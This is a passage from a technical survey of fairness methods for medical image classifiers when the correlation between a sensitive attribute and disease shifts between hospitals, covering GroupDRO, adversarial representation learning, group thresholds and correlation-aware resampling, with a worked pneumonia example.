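Here $P_g$ is the distribution of patients in cell $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each cell, and the weights sum to 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the steps, which repeat throughout training:

1. Pick a cell $g$ at random, and a patient $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Increase the cell's weight according to the loss on that patient: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$.
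3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model in proportion to the cell's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the pneumonia model that uses sex has an average loss of 1.67 for women with pneumonia, 0.83 for men with pneumonia, 0.28 for healthy men and 0.10 for healthy women. If all four weights start at 25% and $\eta_q$ is 0.5, one update for each cell at these average losses raises the weight of women with pneumonia to 38% and lowers that of healthy women to 17%.

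In this example, training produces a model that gives everyone with the shadow a 0.80 probability of pneumonia and everyone without it 0.20. The loss is 0.50 in every cell. Sex no longer affects the prediction, but the scores are too high for a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia, because a model trained to handle any prevalence cannot also be calibrated for the actual one.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, equal weighting of cells and GroupDRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant attribute was correlated with the label. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst cell.

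| Task and correlated attribute | Ordinary training | Equal weighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background of the photograph | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour; gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree; negation words | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

GroupDRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training. It needed regularisation to outperform ordinary training on the worst cell. On the hair-colour task with standard settings, both methods reached only 41.1% accuracy on that cell because both fitted the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

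GroupDRO needs each patient's group during training but not afterwards. It covers changes in group sizes and prevalence as well as a vanishing correlation, but it assumes that patients within each cell will look the same as they did in training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) relaxes that assumption. Before updating the weights, its method alters each training example in the direction that most increases the loss, with a penalty for large alterations.

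### Removing the attribute from the representation

Fair representation learning aims to produce a representation $R$ from which the sensitive attribute can't be predicted. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely used technique, DANN, which was designed to make a network work on a new data source without labels from that source. DANN trains the network against an adversary, a classifier trained to predict an example's source from the representation. In the fairness version, the adversary is trained to predict the patient's group instead.

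Let $\theta_f$ be the parameters of the encoder, the part of the network that computes $R$, and let $\theta_y$ and $\theta_a$ be those of the label classifier and the adversary. With $L_y$ as the average loss in predicting the label and $L_a$ as the average loss in predicting the group, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_a}\; L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_a(\theta_f,\theta_a)$$

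The number $\lambda$ sets the importance of hiding the group relative to predicting the label. Each training step, of size $\mu$, makes three updates:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_a}$$

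Training moves the adversary towards better guesses about the group, while the minus sign inside the brackets moves the encoder towards representations that make those guesses worse. Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder, so standard software can train both.

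If the method succeeded completely, the representation would have the same distribution in every group, $P(R \mid A=a) = P(R \mid A=b)$, a condition called marginal invariance. Every threshold would then satisfy demographic parity. But in the pneumonia training data, 38% of men and 26% of women have the shadow, so even a representation containing only the shadow would violate marginal invariance. To satisfy it, the encoder would have to obscure a real sign of disease.

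Class-conditional DANN, or CDANN, avoids this conflict by comparing men and women with the same label. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes the method as using a separate adversary for each label, with one trained to distinguish sick men from sick women and another to distinguish healthy men from healthy women. A further adversary compares all men with all women after weighting has removed the difference in prevalence. The goal is class-conditional invariance, $P(R \mid Y, A) = P(R \mid Y)$. The shadow meets this condition because it appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones of either sex. The outline of breast tissue differs between men and women with the same label, so the encoder should drop it and keep the shadow.

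Bayes' rule shows what this assumes about the test data:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1)}{P(R \mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1) + P(R \mid Y=0)\,P(Y=0)}$$

The prediction no longer depends on the attribute, so it stays correct when the correlation vanishes, provided that the disease's overall prevalence and appearance stay the same. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) states the same condition on prevalence for models trained on some data sources and used on others. However, invariance in the training data does not guarantee that a model will work on new data. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs a predictor that has class-conditional invariance across its training sources but fails on a new one.

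A penalty can replace the adversary. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures the distance between two groups' representations after a transformation $\phi$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(R) \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(R) \mid A=b] \,\big\rVert^2$$

Training minimises $L_y + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2$. If $\phi$ leaves $R$ unchanged, the penalty compares only the groups' averages and does not detect other differences, such as a difference in spread. In practice, researchers choose a similarity function $k(r,r') = \phi(r)\cdot\phi(r')$, called a kernel, that makes the penalty sensitive to other differences too. They estimate the penalty by adding the average similarity within each group and subtracting twice the average similarity between the groups. For a representation that is 1 with the shadow and 0 without it, if $\phi$ leaves it unchanged, the penalty is $(0.38-0.26)^2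 = 0.014$ across all patients and zero when computed separately for sick and healthy patients.

### Why some information usually remains

Both approaches trade accuracy against removing information about the sensitive attribute, and the outcome depends on $\lambda$. In a case where the outline reveals sex perfectly and the encoder must keep or drop each feature whole, with logarithmic losses and the best possible adversary, dropping the outline raises the label loss by 0.024 and the adversary's loss by 0.685. This improves the DANN objective when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.035. Dropping the shadow as well raises the label loss by 0.126 but the adversary's loss by only 0.008, which improves the objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 15. Between those values, the encoder drops the outline but keeps the shadow, which still gives a slight clue to the patient's sex.

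Ganin and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by how well a chosen class of classifiers can tell them apart, so a weak adversary can miss information that a stronger one would find. In Askari and Golnari's experiment, for example, a small neural network recovered sex after linear erasure. An MMD penalty can also miss a remaining difference if its kernel responds too little to it.

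The encoder also keeps changing during training, so an adversary may fail because it has not yet adapted to the latest change. Its poor performance therefore does not prove that the group information is gone. A better check is to freeze the encoder after training and fit a new, stronger classifier to predict the group. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) likewise concludes that aligning distributions can reduce the differences between data sources but not eliminate them.

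### Choosing a threshold for each group

Post-processing changes how a trained model's scores become decisions, without changing the model. In the pneumonia example, the model that uses sex gives a score of 0.63 to a man with the shadow and 0.31 to a woman with it. If the hospital keeps the threshold of 0.4 for men and lowers it to 0.2 for women, it will flag everyone with the shadow. The true-positive rate is then 80% and the false-positive rate 20% in both sexes, which satisfies equalized odds.

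Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give the general procedure. For each group, one plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which produces a ROC curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the curves meet. Elsewhere, the hospital has to randomise some decisions, which lets it reach points below a group's curve. Among the points that both groups can reach, it chooses the one with the lowest expected cost:

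$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{miss}}\,P(Y=1)\,(1-\text{TPR}) + c_{\text{alarm}}\,P(Y=0)\,\text{FPR}$$

TPR and FPR are the shared true-positive and false-positive rates, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{alarm}}$ are the costs of a missed case and a false alarm.

Randomisation can be hard to defend. In the earlier example of a presentation disparity, flagging everyone with the shadow gives a false-positive rate of 20% in both sexes but true-positive rates of 80% in men and 40% in women. To bring men down to the women's rates, the hospital would have to flag a random 47% of men with the shadow and 13% of men without it, and women would gain nothing. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows more generally that post-processing for equalized odds performs no better than the weakest group's predictions allow, and often worse.

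Thresholds that equalise error rates on one dataset may stop doing so if a new scanner or different labelling rules change the ROC curves. Error rates are also harder to estimate for small groups. A true-positive rate of 80% measured on 100 sick women has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Group thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's group when it makes the decision, which GroupDRO and representation methods do not.

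Thresholds for demographic parity also depend on prevalence. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with the shadow, plus a random 16% of women without it, so that it flags 38% of both sexes in the training population. At the second hospital, the same rule flags 32% of men and 43% of women, so the adjustment that compensated for the correlation in training now creates a disparity.

### Training for the correlation expected at deployment

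Roh and colleagues show that the same problem affects fairness methods that act during training. Their analysis starts from the correlation coefficient $\rho$, which was 0.25 in the pneumonia data. When overall prevalence and group sizes stay fixed, $\rho$ is proportional to a simpler quantity, the difference in prevalence between the groups:

$$c = P(Y=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0)$$

In the pneumonia data, $c$ is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which limits how accurate a model can be under demographic parity. A perfect classifier would flag 30% of men and 10% of women, so a model that flags both sexes at the same rate must be wrong about at least 10% of patients. At the second hospital, $c$ is zero, so a perfect classifier would satisfy parity. If a model lost accuracy in training to satisfy parity, that loss may therefore be unnecessary at the second hospital.

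A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, so the correlation sets no such limit there, although Roh and colleagues found in an experiment that a higher correlation still worsened the trade-off for imperfect models. A limit returns if a model has to satisfy both criteria. If no gap in either criterion may exceed $\varepsilon$, then

$$|c| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \le 2\varepsilon$$

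where the two rates are those of either group. A pneumonia model with rates of 80% and 20% has $0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.12$, so at least one of its gaps must be six percentage points or more. The only ways to lower this limit are to make the model less informative or to change the data.

Roh and colleagues change the data. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate a range $[\alpha,\beta]$ for the value of $c$ at deployment.
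2. Find new shares $w'_{y,a}$ for the four cells that put $c$ in this range while staying as close as possible to the original shares $w_{y,a}$.
3. Resample the training data to the new shares, then apply an existing fairness method.

The second step is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w'} \sum_{y,a} (w_{y,a} - w'_{y,a})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \le \frac{w'_{1,1}}{w'_{1,1}+w'_{0,1}} - \frac{w'_{1,0}}{w'_{1,0}+w'_{0,0}} \le \beta$$

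The new shares must also sum to 1, and the user sets small limits on how much overall prevalence and group sizes may change. The constraint on $c$ makes the problem hard to solve exactly, so Roh and colleagues solve an easier approximation, a semidefinite relaxation.

If the hospital expects no correlation and keeps prevalence and group sizes fixed, the weights are the same as in the table at the start of the section. If it expects half the original correlation, with prevalences of 25% in men and 15% in women, the weights are closer to 1: 0.83 for men with pneumonia, 1.07 for men without it, 1.50 for women with it and 0.94 for women without it.

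The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The datasets were a synthetic one, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended) and AdultCensus (American incomes from the 1990s). For the first three rows of the table, Roh and colleagues resampled the test data to halve $c$ and gave their method the exact new value. In the last row, the test data were incomes from the 2010s, and their method had to estimate $c$. Every row uses FairBatch as the fairness method, which adjusts the mix of groups in each batch of training examples. The parity gap is the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

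| Test data | FairBatch alone: accuracy, parity gap | With resampling first: accuracy, parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82.1%, 0.048 | 83.6%, 0.003 |
| COMPAS | 64.7%, 0.038 | 64.8%, 0.027 |
| AdultCensus | 82.5%, 0.017 | 82.4%, 0.008 |
| Incomes from the 2010s | 64.3%, 0.128 | 69.4%, 0.068 |

On the synthetic data, the result nearly matched the 83.8% accuracy and 0.003 gap of a model trained on the test distribution itself. Standard reweighting, which aims to remove all of the correlation, worked less well. Applying it before FairBatch gave a gap of 0.055 on the synthetic data and 0.094 on COMPAS, both larger than with FairBatch alone. Half of the correlation remained in those test data, so reweighting removed too much.

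The COMPAS improvement is small compared with the variation between training runs. When Roh and colleagues required both parity and equalized odds on COMPAS, resampling before applying an adversarial method slightly increased the larger gap, from 0.111 to 0.117. None of the experiments used images or the kind of neural network used to analyze scans.

### What must be known about deployment

To estimate $c$, the hospital needs the label and group of a sample of its new patients, but not their scans. Roh and colleagues prove that the estimate will be within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$ if each group contributes at least

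$$n = \frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

patients. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 876 patients per group, and halving the margin requires four times as many. The formula is cautious, and actual errors are often much smaller. In the income experiment, 1,000 people in total gave an estimate of 0.140, when the true value was 0.147.

A rough estimate of the correlation at deployment can be enough. In one synthetic test, the true correlation was 60% of its training value. Resampling improved accuracy for every assumed value from 10% to 70% and reduced the parity gap when the assumed value was above 30%. If the user specified a very wide range, the results approached those of FairBatch alone. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* says this kind of shift is easier to handle when the correlation is stronger in training than at deployment. When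 Roh and colleagues tested correlations that were stronger at deployment, resampling kept the parity gap small but lowered accuracy somewhat.

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (2024) addresses data in which both the inputs and the correlation change. Its model separates the content of an input from variation between data sources, then learns a fair representation of that content.

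Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, propose a method that needs no new labels. It estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabelled patient data, corrects the model's probabilities, and chooses new group thresholds to restore demographic parity. The hospital must still know each patient's group, and $P(X \mid Y, A)$ must not have changed.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, aim for guarantees that need no deployment data. They combine several predictors, each trained with different weights, so that the result changes little as the mix of groups changes. For equal true-positive rates, they vary the mix of groups among patients with the disease while keeping overall prevalence and $P(X \mid Y, A)$ fixed, which includes the vanishing correlation. If $\pi$ is the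 share of women among the sick, the overall true-positive rate is

$$\text{TPR}(\pi) = \text{TPR}_{\text{men}} + \pi\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{women}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men}})$$

The pneumonia model that uses sex detects 80% of sick men and no sick women. As women's share of the sick rises from 25% in training to 50% at the second hospital, its overall true-positive rate falls from 60% to 40%. If the model had equal rates for men and women, its overall true-positive rate would not change. The guarantee for demographic parity is narrower. It covers only changes in the sizes of the groups, with the prevalence within each group fixed, so it does not cover a correlation that disappears.

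## When does removing sensitive information improve accuracy?

Researchers first developed fair representation learning to enforce demographic parity, even if this made predictions somewhat less accurate. Others later tried to use it to make predictions more accurate for every group, with mixed results. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning*, Jones and colleagues argue that this cannot work when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They also trained 660 models to see whether the method helps when a bias in the training data is absent at test time.

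### Effectiveness and harmlessness

A fair representation is *effective* if it contains no information about the sensitive attribute when ordinary training would have encoded some. It is *harmless* if it keeps everything in the image that helps predict the label at test time. Jones and colleagues define both properties with mutual information, $I(U;V)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent.

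$$\text{Effective:}\quad I_{\text{train}}(A; R^{\text{ERM}}) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R^{\text{FRL}}) = 0$$

$$\text{Harmless:}\quad I_{\text{test}}(Y; R^{\text{FRL}}) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_Z, X_A)$$

Here $R^{\text{ERM}}$ is the representation that ordinary training produces, and $R^{\text{FRL}}$ is the fair representation. As before, the disease causes the image features $X_Z$, and the attribute causes the features $X_A$.

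Suppose the scans in the pneumonia example show only the shadow and an outline of the body that reveals the patient's sex perfectly. The table gives the mutual information at each hospital, in the same units as the logarithmic loss.

| Information | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| About the diagnosis, from the shadow | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| About the diagnosis, added by the outline | 0.024 | 0 |
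| About sex, from the shadow | 0.008 | 0 |

The proof has four steps:

1. Ordinary training encodes the features that help to predict the label in the training data and ignores the rest. This is an assumption.
2. If the training data are unbiased, $X_A$ adds nothing once $X_Z$ is known. Ordinary training then ignores $X_A$, which leaves nothing to remove. Effectiveness therefore requires biased training data.
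3. A fair representation can depend only on $X_Z$, because $X_A$ reveals the group. The information in the whole image is $I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$, and a representation computed from $X_Z$ can contain at most the first term. Harmlessness therefore requires the second term to be zero at test time, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. If the training and test distributions are the same, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once, so no representation is both effective and harmless.

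In the pneumonia example, dropping the outline loses 0.024 at the training hospital and nothing at the second. The proof does not give the size of the loss in general, but it covers any kind of bias that makes $X_A$ useful, including all three disparities.

Jones and colleagues use this result to explain four earlier comparisons in which fair representation learning did not consistently outperform ordinary training. Researchers usually test a method by splitting one dataset at random, which gives the training and test data the same distribution. If the dataset is biased, a model that has learned the bias will score well on the test.

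### Does ordinary training ignore useless information?

The assumption in step 1 can fail if a network has too little data or has not finished training. It might then use a patient's sex even though sex does not help predict the label. Removing the information could then improve accuracy even on unbiased data, because the network would have fewer wrong patterns to learn. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large networks trained to completion on large datasets. Their argument is weaker for a rare disease in a small group, since even a large dataset may contain few such cases.

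An earlier experiment gives the assumption some support. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) froze the networks trained in their mislabelling experiment, described earlier, and refitted only the final layer to predict the patient's group. Networks trained on the altered labels encoded more about the group when the images contained more information about it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association, but with only eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, a real one could easily have gone unnoticed.

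The assumption fits foundation models less well. Their developers train them for many purposes, so a feature that is useless for diagnosing pneumonia may still be useful for something else. This may explain why Askari and Golnari could read sex from a general-purpose network not specialised in radiology.

### A gap in the proof when prevalence differs

Steps 2 and 3 treat the disease features as uninformative about the group. This holds in the simplest causal graph, but not when prevalence differs between groups. In the pneumonia training data, prevalence differs by sex, so the shadow is a slight clue to sex.

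Suppose a representation depends only on the disease features, and the disease looks the same in both groups. For any value $r$ of the representation, the difference between the groups is then

$$P(r \mid a) - P(r \mid b) = \big[P(Z{=}1 \mid a) - P(Z{=}1 \mid b)\big] \times \big[P(r \mid Z{=}1) - P(r \mid Z{=}0)\big]$$

For the shadow, this gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which is the difference between the shares of men (38%) and women (26%) who have it. Marginal invariance, which $R^{\text{FRL}}$ must satisfy, requires the left side to be zero for every $r$. If prevalence differs between groups, the second bracket must then be zero, so the representation has the same distribution in sick and healthy patients and contains no information about the disease.

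An encoder can do better by using the outline to compensate for the difference in prevalence. For example, it could hide the shadow in 32% of the men who have it, choosing them by some irrelevant detail of the image. The shadow would then appear in the representations of 26% of each sex. This satisfies marginal invariance, but the representation depends on $X_A$, which step 3 rules out. At the second hospital, 160 of every 200 sick men have the shadow on their scans, but it would appear in the representations of only 109.

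Any encoder that satisfies exact marginal invariance loses some information about the disease, even though the training data are biased and the correlation is absent from the unbiased test data. The second hospital needs to know whether each patient has the shadow, and any representation that always reveals this must be distributed differently for men and women in the training data.

Removal can therefore be effective and harmless only when the training data are biased and the test data are unbiased, but these conditions are not enough to ensure this. Jones and colleagues say that invariance does not guarantee that a network will recover the disease features. As explained earlier, an adversary with moderate weight, or a class-conditional one, can leave the shadow in place.

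The conclusion about identical distributions still holds despite this gap, for a simpler reason. Suppose a representation is independent of sex and still allows the best possible prediction for every patient. The predicted probabilities must then have the same distribution in men and women. A model trained in the ordinary way that encoded only those probabilities would already be independent of sex, so there would be nothing to remove. Because the average predicted probability in each sex equals that sex's prevalence, no such representation exists when prevalence differs between the sexes.

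### What happened in the experiments

Jones and colleagues used two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs. Each model classified patients as having any disease or none. The sensitive attributes were sex, age, race and skin type, which gave the same eleven combinations of dataset and attribute as in the 2023 study.

For each combination, the researchers made three biased versions of the training data by changing half of the positive cases in one group. Depending on the attribute, that group was women, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or people with darker skin. They trained ordinary models, models with an adversary and models with a class-conditional adversary on the original data and on each biased version. They ran each setup five times, which produced 660 models in total. They tested every model on unaltered images and compared accuracy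 within each group.

The table summarises the results for the standard adversary. The sizes are approximate.

| Training data | Change to half of one group's positive cases | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | No gain for either group; losses of up to about 20 percentage points |
| Presentation disparity | Reduced sharpness | Gains of a few points for the changed group when separability was high; losses of up to about 10 points elsewhere |
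| Prevalence disparity | Removed from the data | Little benefit; losses of up to about 30 points |
| Annotation disparity | Relabelled as negative | Little benefit; losses of up to about 30 points |

The result in the first row is consistent with the proof. In the other rows, Jones and colleagues treat the training data as biased and the test data as unbiased. Removal could therefore help without contradicting the proof, but it clearly did so only for presentation disparities. Results for the class-conditional adversary followed the same pattern.

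The conflict between marginal invariance and unequal prevalence may explain part of the standard adversary's disappointing result in the third row. It cannot explain why the class-conditional version did no better, since that method should be able to keep the disease features.

Using accuracy as the measure may also have hidden some benefits of removal. In the pneumonia example, ignoring sex greatly reduced the number of missed cases among women at the second hospital but left accuracy unchanged. Removing a vanished correlation can therefore change who receives treatment without changing accuracy. Removal could have looked better in a comparison of missed cases, although losses of 30 points would still be unacceptable.

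The training procedure may also have contributed to the losses. Jones and colleagues chose one weight for each type of adversary and used it on all the datasets. They made sure that the adversary could not predict the group more accurately than by guessing the most common one. A weight strong enough to hide sex in a chest X-ray may be needlessly strong for a retinal photograph that hardly reveals it. Tuning the weight to each dataset might therefore reduce the large losses seen with a fixed weight.

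### The role of subgroup separability

Subgroup separability, a term from the 2023 study, is how accurately a classifier can predict a patient's group from the image, measured by the AUC values given earlier. In the removal experiments, accuracy fell substantially for both groups when separability was low, but when separability was high, removal improved accuracy for the changed group and roughly maintained it for the other.

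Jones and colleagues tested this association with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of the combinations on two measures. Eleven combinations make 55 pairs. In 44 of them, the combination with higher separability also had the better result for removal in the unchanged group ($\tau$ = 0.600, p = 0.0099). The same was true of 43 pairs in the changed group ($\tau$ = 0.564, p = 0.0165). With the class-conditional adversary, the counts were 46 for the unchanged group and 44 for the changed group.

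Their explanation is that when a group is hard to identify, the features that reveal it may be entangled with those that reveal the disease. In the extreme case, a scan shows only the shadow. The AUC for predicting sex in the pneumonia training data would then be only 0.56, all of it due to a sign of disease. An ordinary model would already give everyone with the shadow a 50% probability, which is correct at the second hospital. An adversary could only make the predictions worse, because hiding sex would mean hiding the shadow. If the scan also shows the outline, the ordinary model makes errors at the second hospital, and an adversary can correct them by removing the outline, which is not a sign of disease.

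But other differences between the datasets could also explain the results. All six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 involve chest X-rays, and the other five involve skin or retinal images, so disease, dataset size and image type vary along with separability. The eleven results are also less independent than the p-values require, because several attributes come from the same images. A stronger test would vary separability within one dataset, for instance by adding marks that reveal the group with varying reliability.

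Separability also affects how biased labels cause harm. Suppose that 20% of both sexes have pneumonia, the shadow looks the same in both, and doctors record some sick women as healthy. The next table gives the probability of pneumonia that a model would learn for a patient with the shadow. The correct probability is always 50%, and the hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is 40% or above.

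| Sick women recorded as healthy | Man, if the scan reveals sex | Woman, if the scan reveals sex | Everyone, if the scan does not reveal sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

When a quarter of sick women are mislabelled, the model fails women only if it can identify them. This matches the result of the mislabelling experiment by Jones and colleagues. When half are mislabelled, a model that cannot identify sex treats nobody. It has no fairness gap, so a test that only compares men with women would miss the problem.

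*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* reports a similar effect inside a network. When the researchers biased the labels of a group that the network could not distinguish from the others, its representations of every group shifted.

Removing sex from the representation would move a model from the middle columns of the table to the last one. With 25% mislabelling, this helps women and doesn't harm men at the chosen threshold. With 50%, it makes the groups equal by failing the men as well, an outcome known as levelling down. The 2025 experiments mislabelled 50% of one group's positive cases, which may be one reason removal helped so little there.

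The example also shows that a harmless representation does not ensure an accurate classifier. A representation that keeps the shadow and drops the outline is harmless by definition, because it contains everything needed for a correct diagnosis at test time. But the classifier that turns the representation into a score still learns from the wrong labels.

### Separation inside the model

A classifier trained to predict sex may succeed even when a model trained to detect disease has no need to represent men and women differently. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied differences in how the second kind of model represents groups, which they call latent separation. They wanted to predict when a model's accuracy for a group depends on that group's share of the training data.

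Separation here means the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for patients who have the same label but belong to different groups. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any single event under the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for both labels. Two classifiers that use the same fixed representation, but that developers trained on different mixes of the groups, will then satisfy

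$$\big|\text{Acc}_1(a) - \text{Acc}_2(a)\big| \le 2\varepsilon + \big|\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_2\big|$$

Here $\text{Acc}(a)$ is accuracy within group $a$, and $\text{Acc}$ is accuracy across all groups, both averaged over positive and negative cases. If sick men and sick women have nearly the same representations, and so do healthy men and healthy women, any classifier must treat the two sexes almost alike. So the mix is guaranteed to matter little when $\varepsilon$ is low, but not when it is high.

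To test the idea, Alloula and colleagues varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits. The next table shows some of their results alongside the separability measured in 2023. The last column is the estimated gain in a group's accuracy when its share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups.

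| Images and attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, race | 0.95 | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays, age | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| Skin images, sex | 0.72 | 5.8 |

A group's share of the training data doesn't necessarily matter just because the group is easy to identify. Sex is almost perfectly predictable from a chest X-ray, but a model trained only on men detected fluid around the lungs almost as well in women. Sex is harder to predict from skin images, yet the mix of men and women in the training data mattered more. The skin dataset was also much smaller, and the researchers used a different kind of network for it, so the contrast has more than one possible cause.

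Latent separation correlated with sensitivity to the training mix in all three real datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues trained the whole network. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across datasets, distance measures and training methods. Simpler explanations were less consistent. For example, the original model's performance on a group correlated with sensitivity strongly for online comments, moderately for chest X-rays and hardly at all for skin images.

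The estimates of separation are rough where data are scarce. In the skin dataset, even randomly chosen groups appeared to differ by more than 0.25, so the guarantee is nearly useless there.

To test whether latent separation causes sensitivity to the training mix, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the average representations of front-view and side-view chest X-rays with the same label. The penalty reduced separation by 13% across five attributes that initially had high separation, including view, scanner type and age. Sensitivity fell from 1.0 percentage point to zero, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. They note that they did not try to preserve accuracy.

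Still, the loss is what we would expect from the proof. A disease looks different from the front and from the side, and the test images included both views, so removing the information that distinguished them made the model less accurate.

Balancing the training data may sometimes be an easier alternative to removing sensitive information. Two foundation models for radiology separated sex and age more than a network trained only to detect fluid around the lungs did, but they separated imaging variables even more. Balancing the data by view or type of scanner raised accuracy within the groups by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. A developer could measure separation before deciding which extra data to collect.

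These experiments changed the number of patients from each group but not the prevalence of disease within each group, so they do not show what happens when a correlation disappears. Even if a network can recognise pneumonia in women without training on extra scans of them, it might still underestimate their risk because few of the women in its training data had the disease.

### How far does injected bias resemble real bias?

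Jones and colleagues created the bias themselves, so they knew what had changed between training and testing. They treated the original datasets as unbiased, although they acknowledge that real datasets usually contain some bias already. This existing bias could matter, since Alloula and colleagues report that in one of the same chest X-ray collections, 28% of images from patients over 60 showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of images from younger patients.

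Dropping half of the older patients' positive cases would lower their prevalence from 28% to 16%, the same as for younger patients. This would remove a correlation from the training data that would reappear at test time, which is the reverse of the intended experiment. Jones and colleagues combined all diseases into a single label, so their numbers would differ, but the problem could arise wherever the group whose cases were dropped was originally the sicker one. It could also help explain why removing sensitive information did badly under prevalence disparities and on the original data.

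Removal clearly helped only under the presentation disparity, and that setting may have favoured it the most. Jones and colleagues reduced the sharpness of images only if the patient was sick and belonged to the chosen group. If a network can detect this change, the change becomes a perfect sign of both disease and group in the training data. An adversary that hides the group will then also hide this artificial shortcut, which is absent from the test images. Real presentation disparities seldom add a separate mark that an adversary could erase. For example, there is no such mark when sick women are simply less likely than sick men to have a shadow.

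Similar differences may explain why earlier tests gave different results. Adversarial methods succeeded on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, where a network can identify a digit from its shape without using colour. They failed on the everyday photographs described earlier, where removing colour also changed features of the objects.

Injected errors are also more random than real ones. Jones and colleagues chose at random which cases to drop or relabel, but doctors are probably more likely to miss mild or unusual cases, and patients with poor access to care may arrive only when they are very ill. Such selection changes both the number of recorded cases and what they look like. In a real hospital, a prevalence disparity may therefore come with a presentation disparity, but the experiments studied each separately.

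Testing with real bias instead of injected bias is difficult. As Jones and colleagues point out, a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but researchers seldom know all the biases in a real dataset. Anyone who had an unbiased dataset could also train on it directly and would not need to remove sensitive information. This objection is weaker when the unbiased dataset is small, because a few hundred patients with carefully checked diagnoses may be too few to train a network but enough to reveal a loss of 20 or 30 percentage points.

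## Which fairness criteria still hold after the correlation has gone?

Before a hospital starts using a model, it can measure how the model treats men and women in the training population. If the correlation later disappears and only the prevalence within each group changes, the measurements of equalized odds will still be right, but those of demographic parity and calibration generally will not.

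### Error rates stay the same within each group

When only $P(Y \mid A)$ changes, the scans of sick women look the same on average at both hospitals, and so do those of healthy women, sick men and healthy men. A fixed classifier computes its decision from the scan and perhaps the patient's sex, so it flags the same share of each of these four cells at both hospitals. With the environment variable $S$ equal to 0 for the training data and 1 for the second hospital,

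$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a, S=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a, S=0)$$

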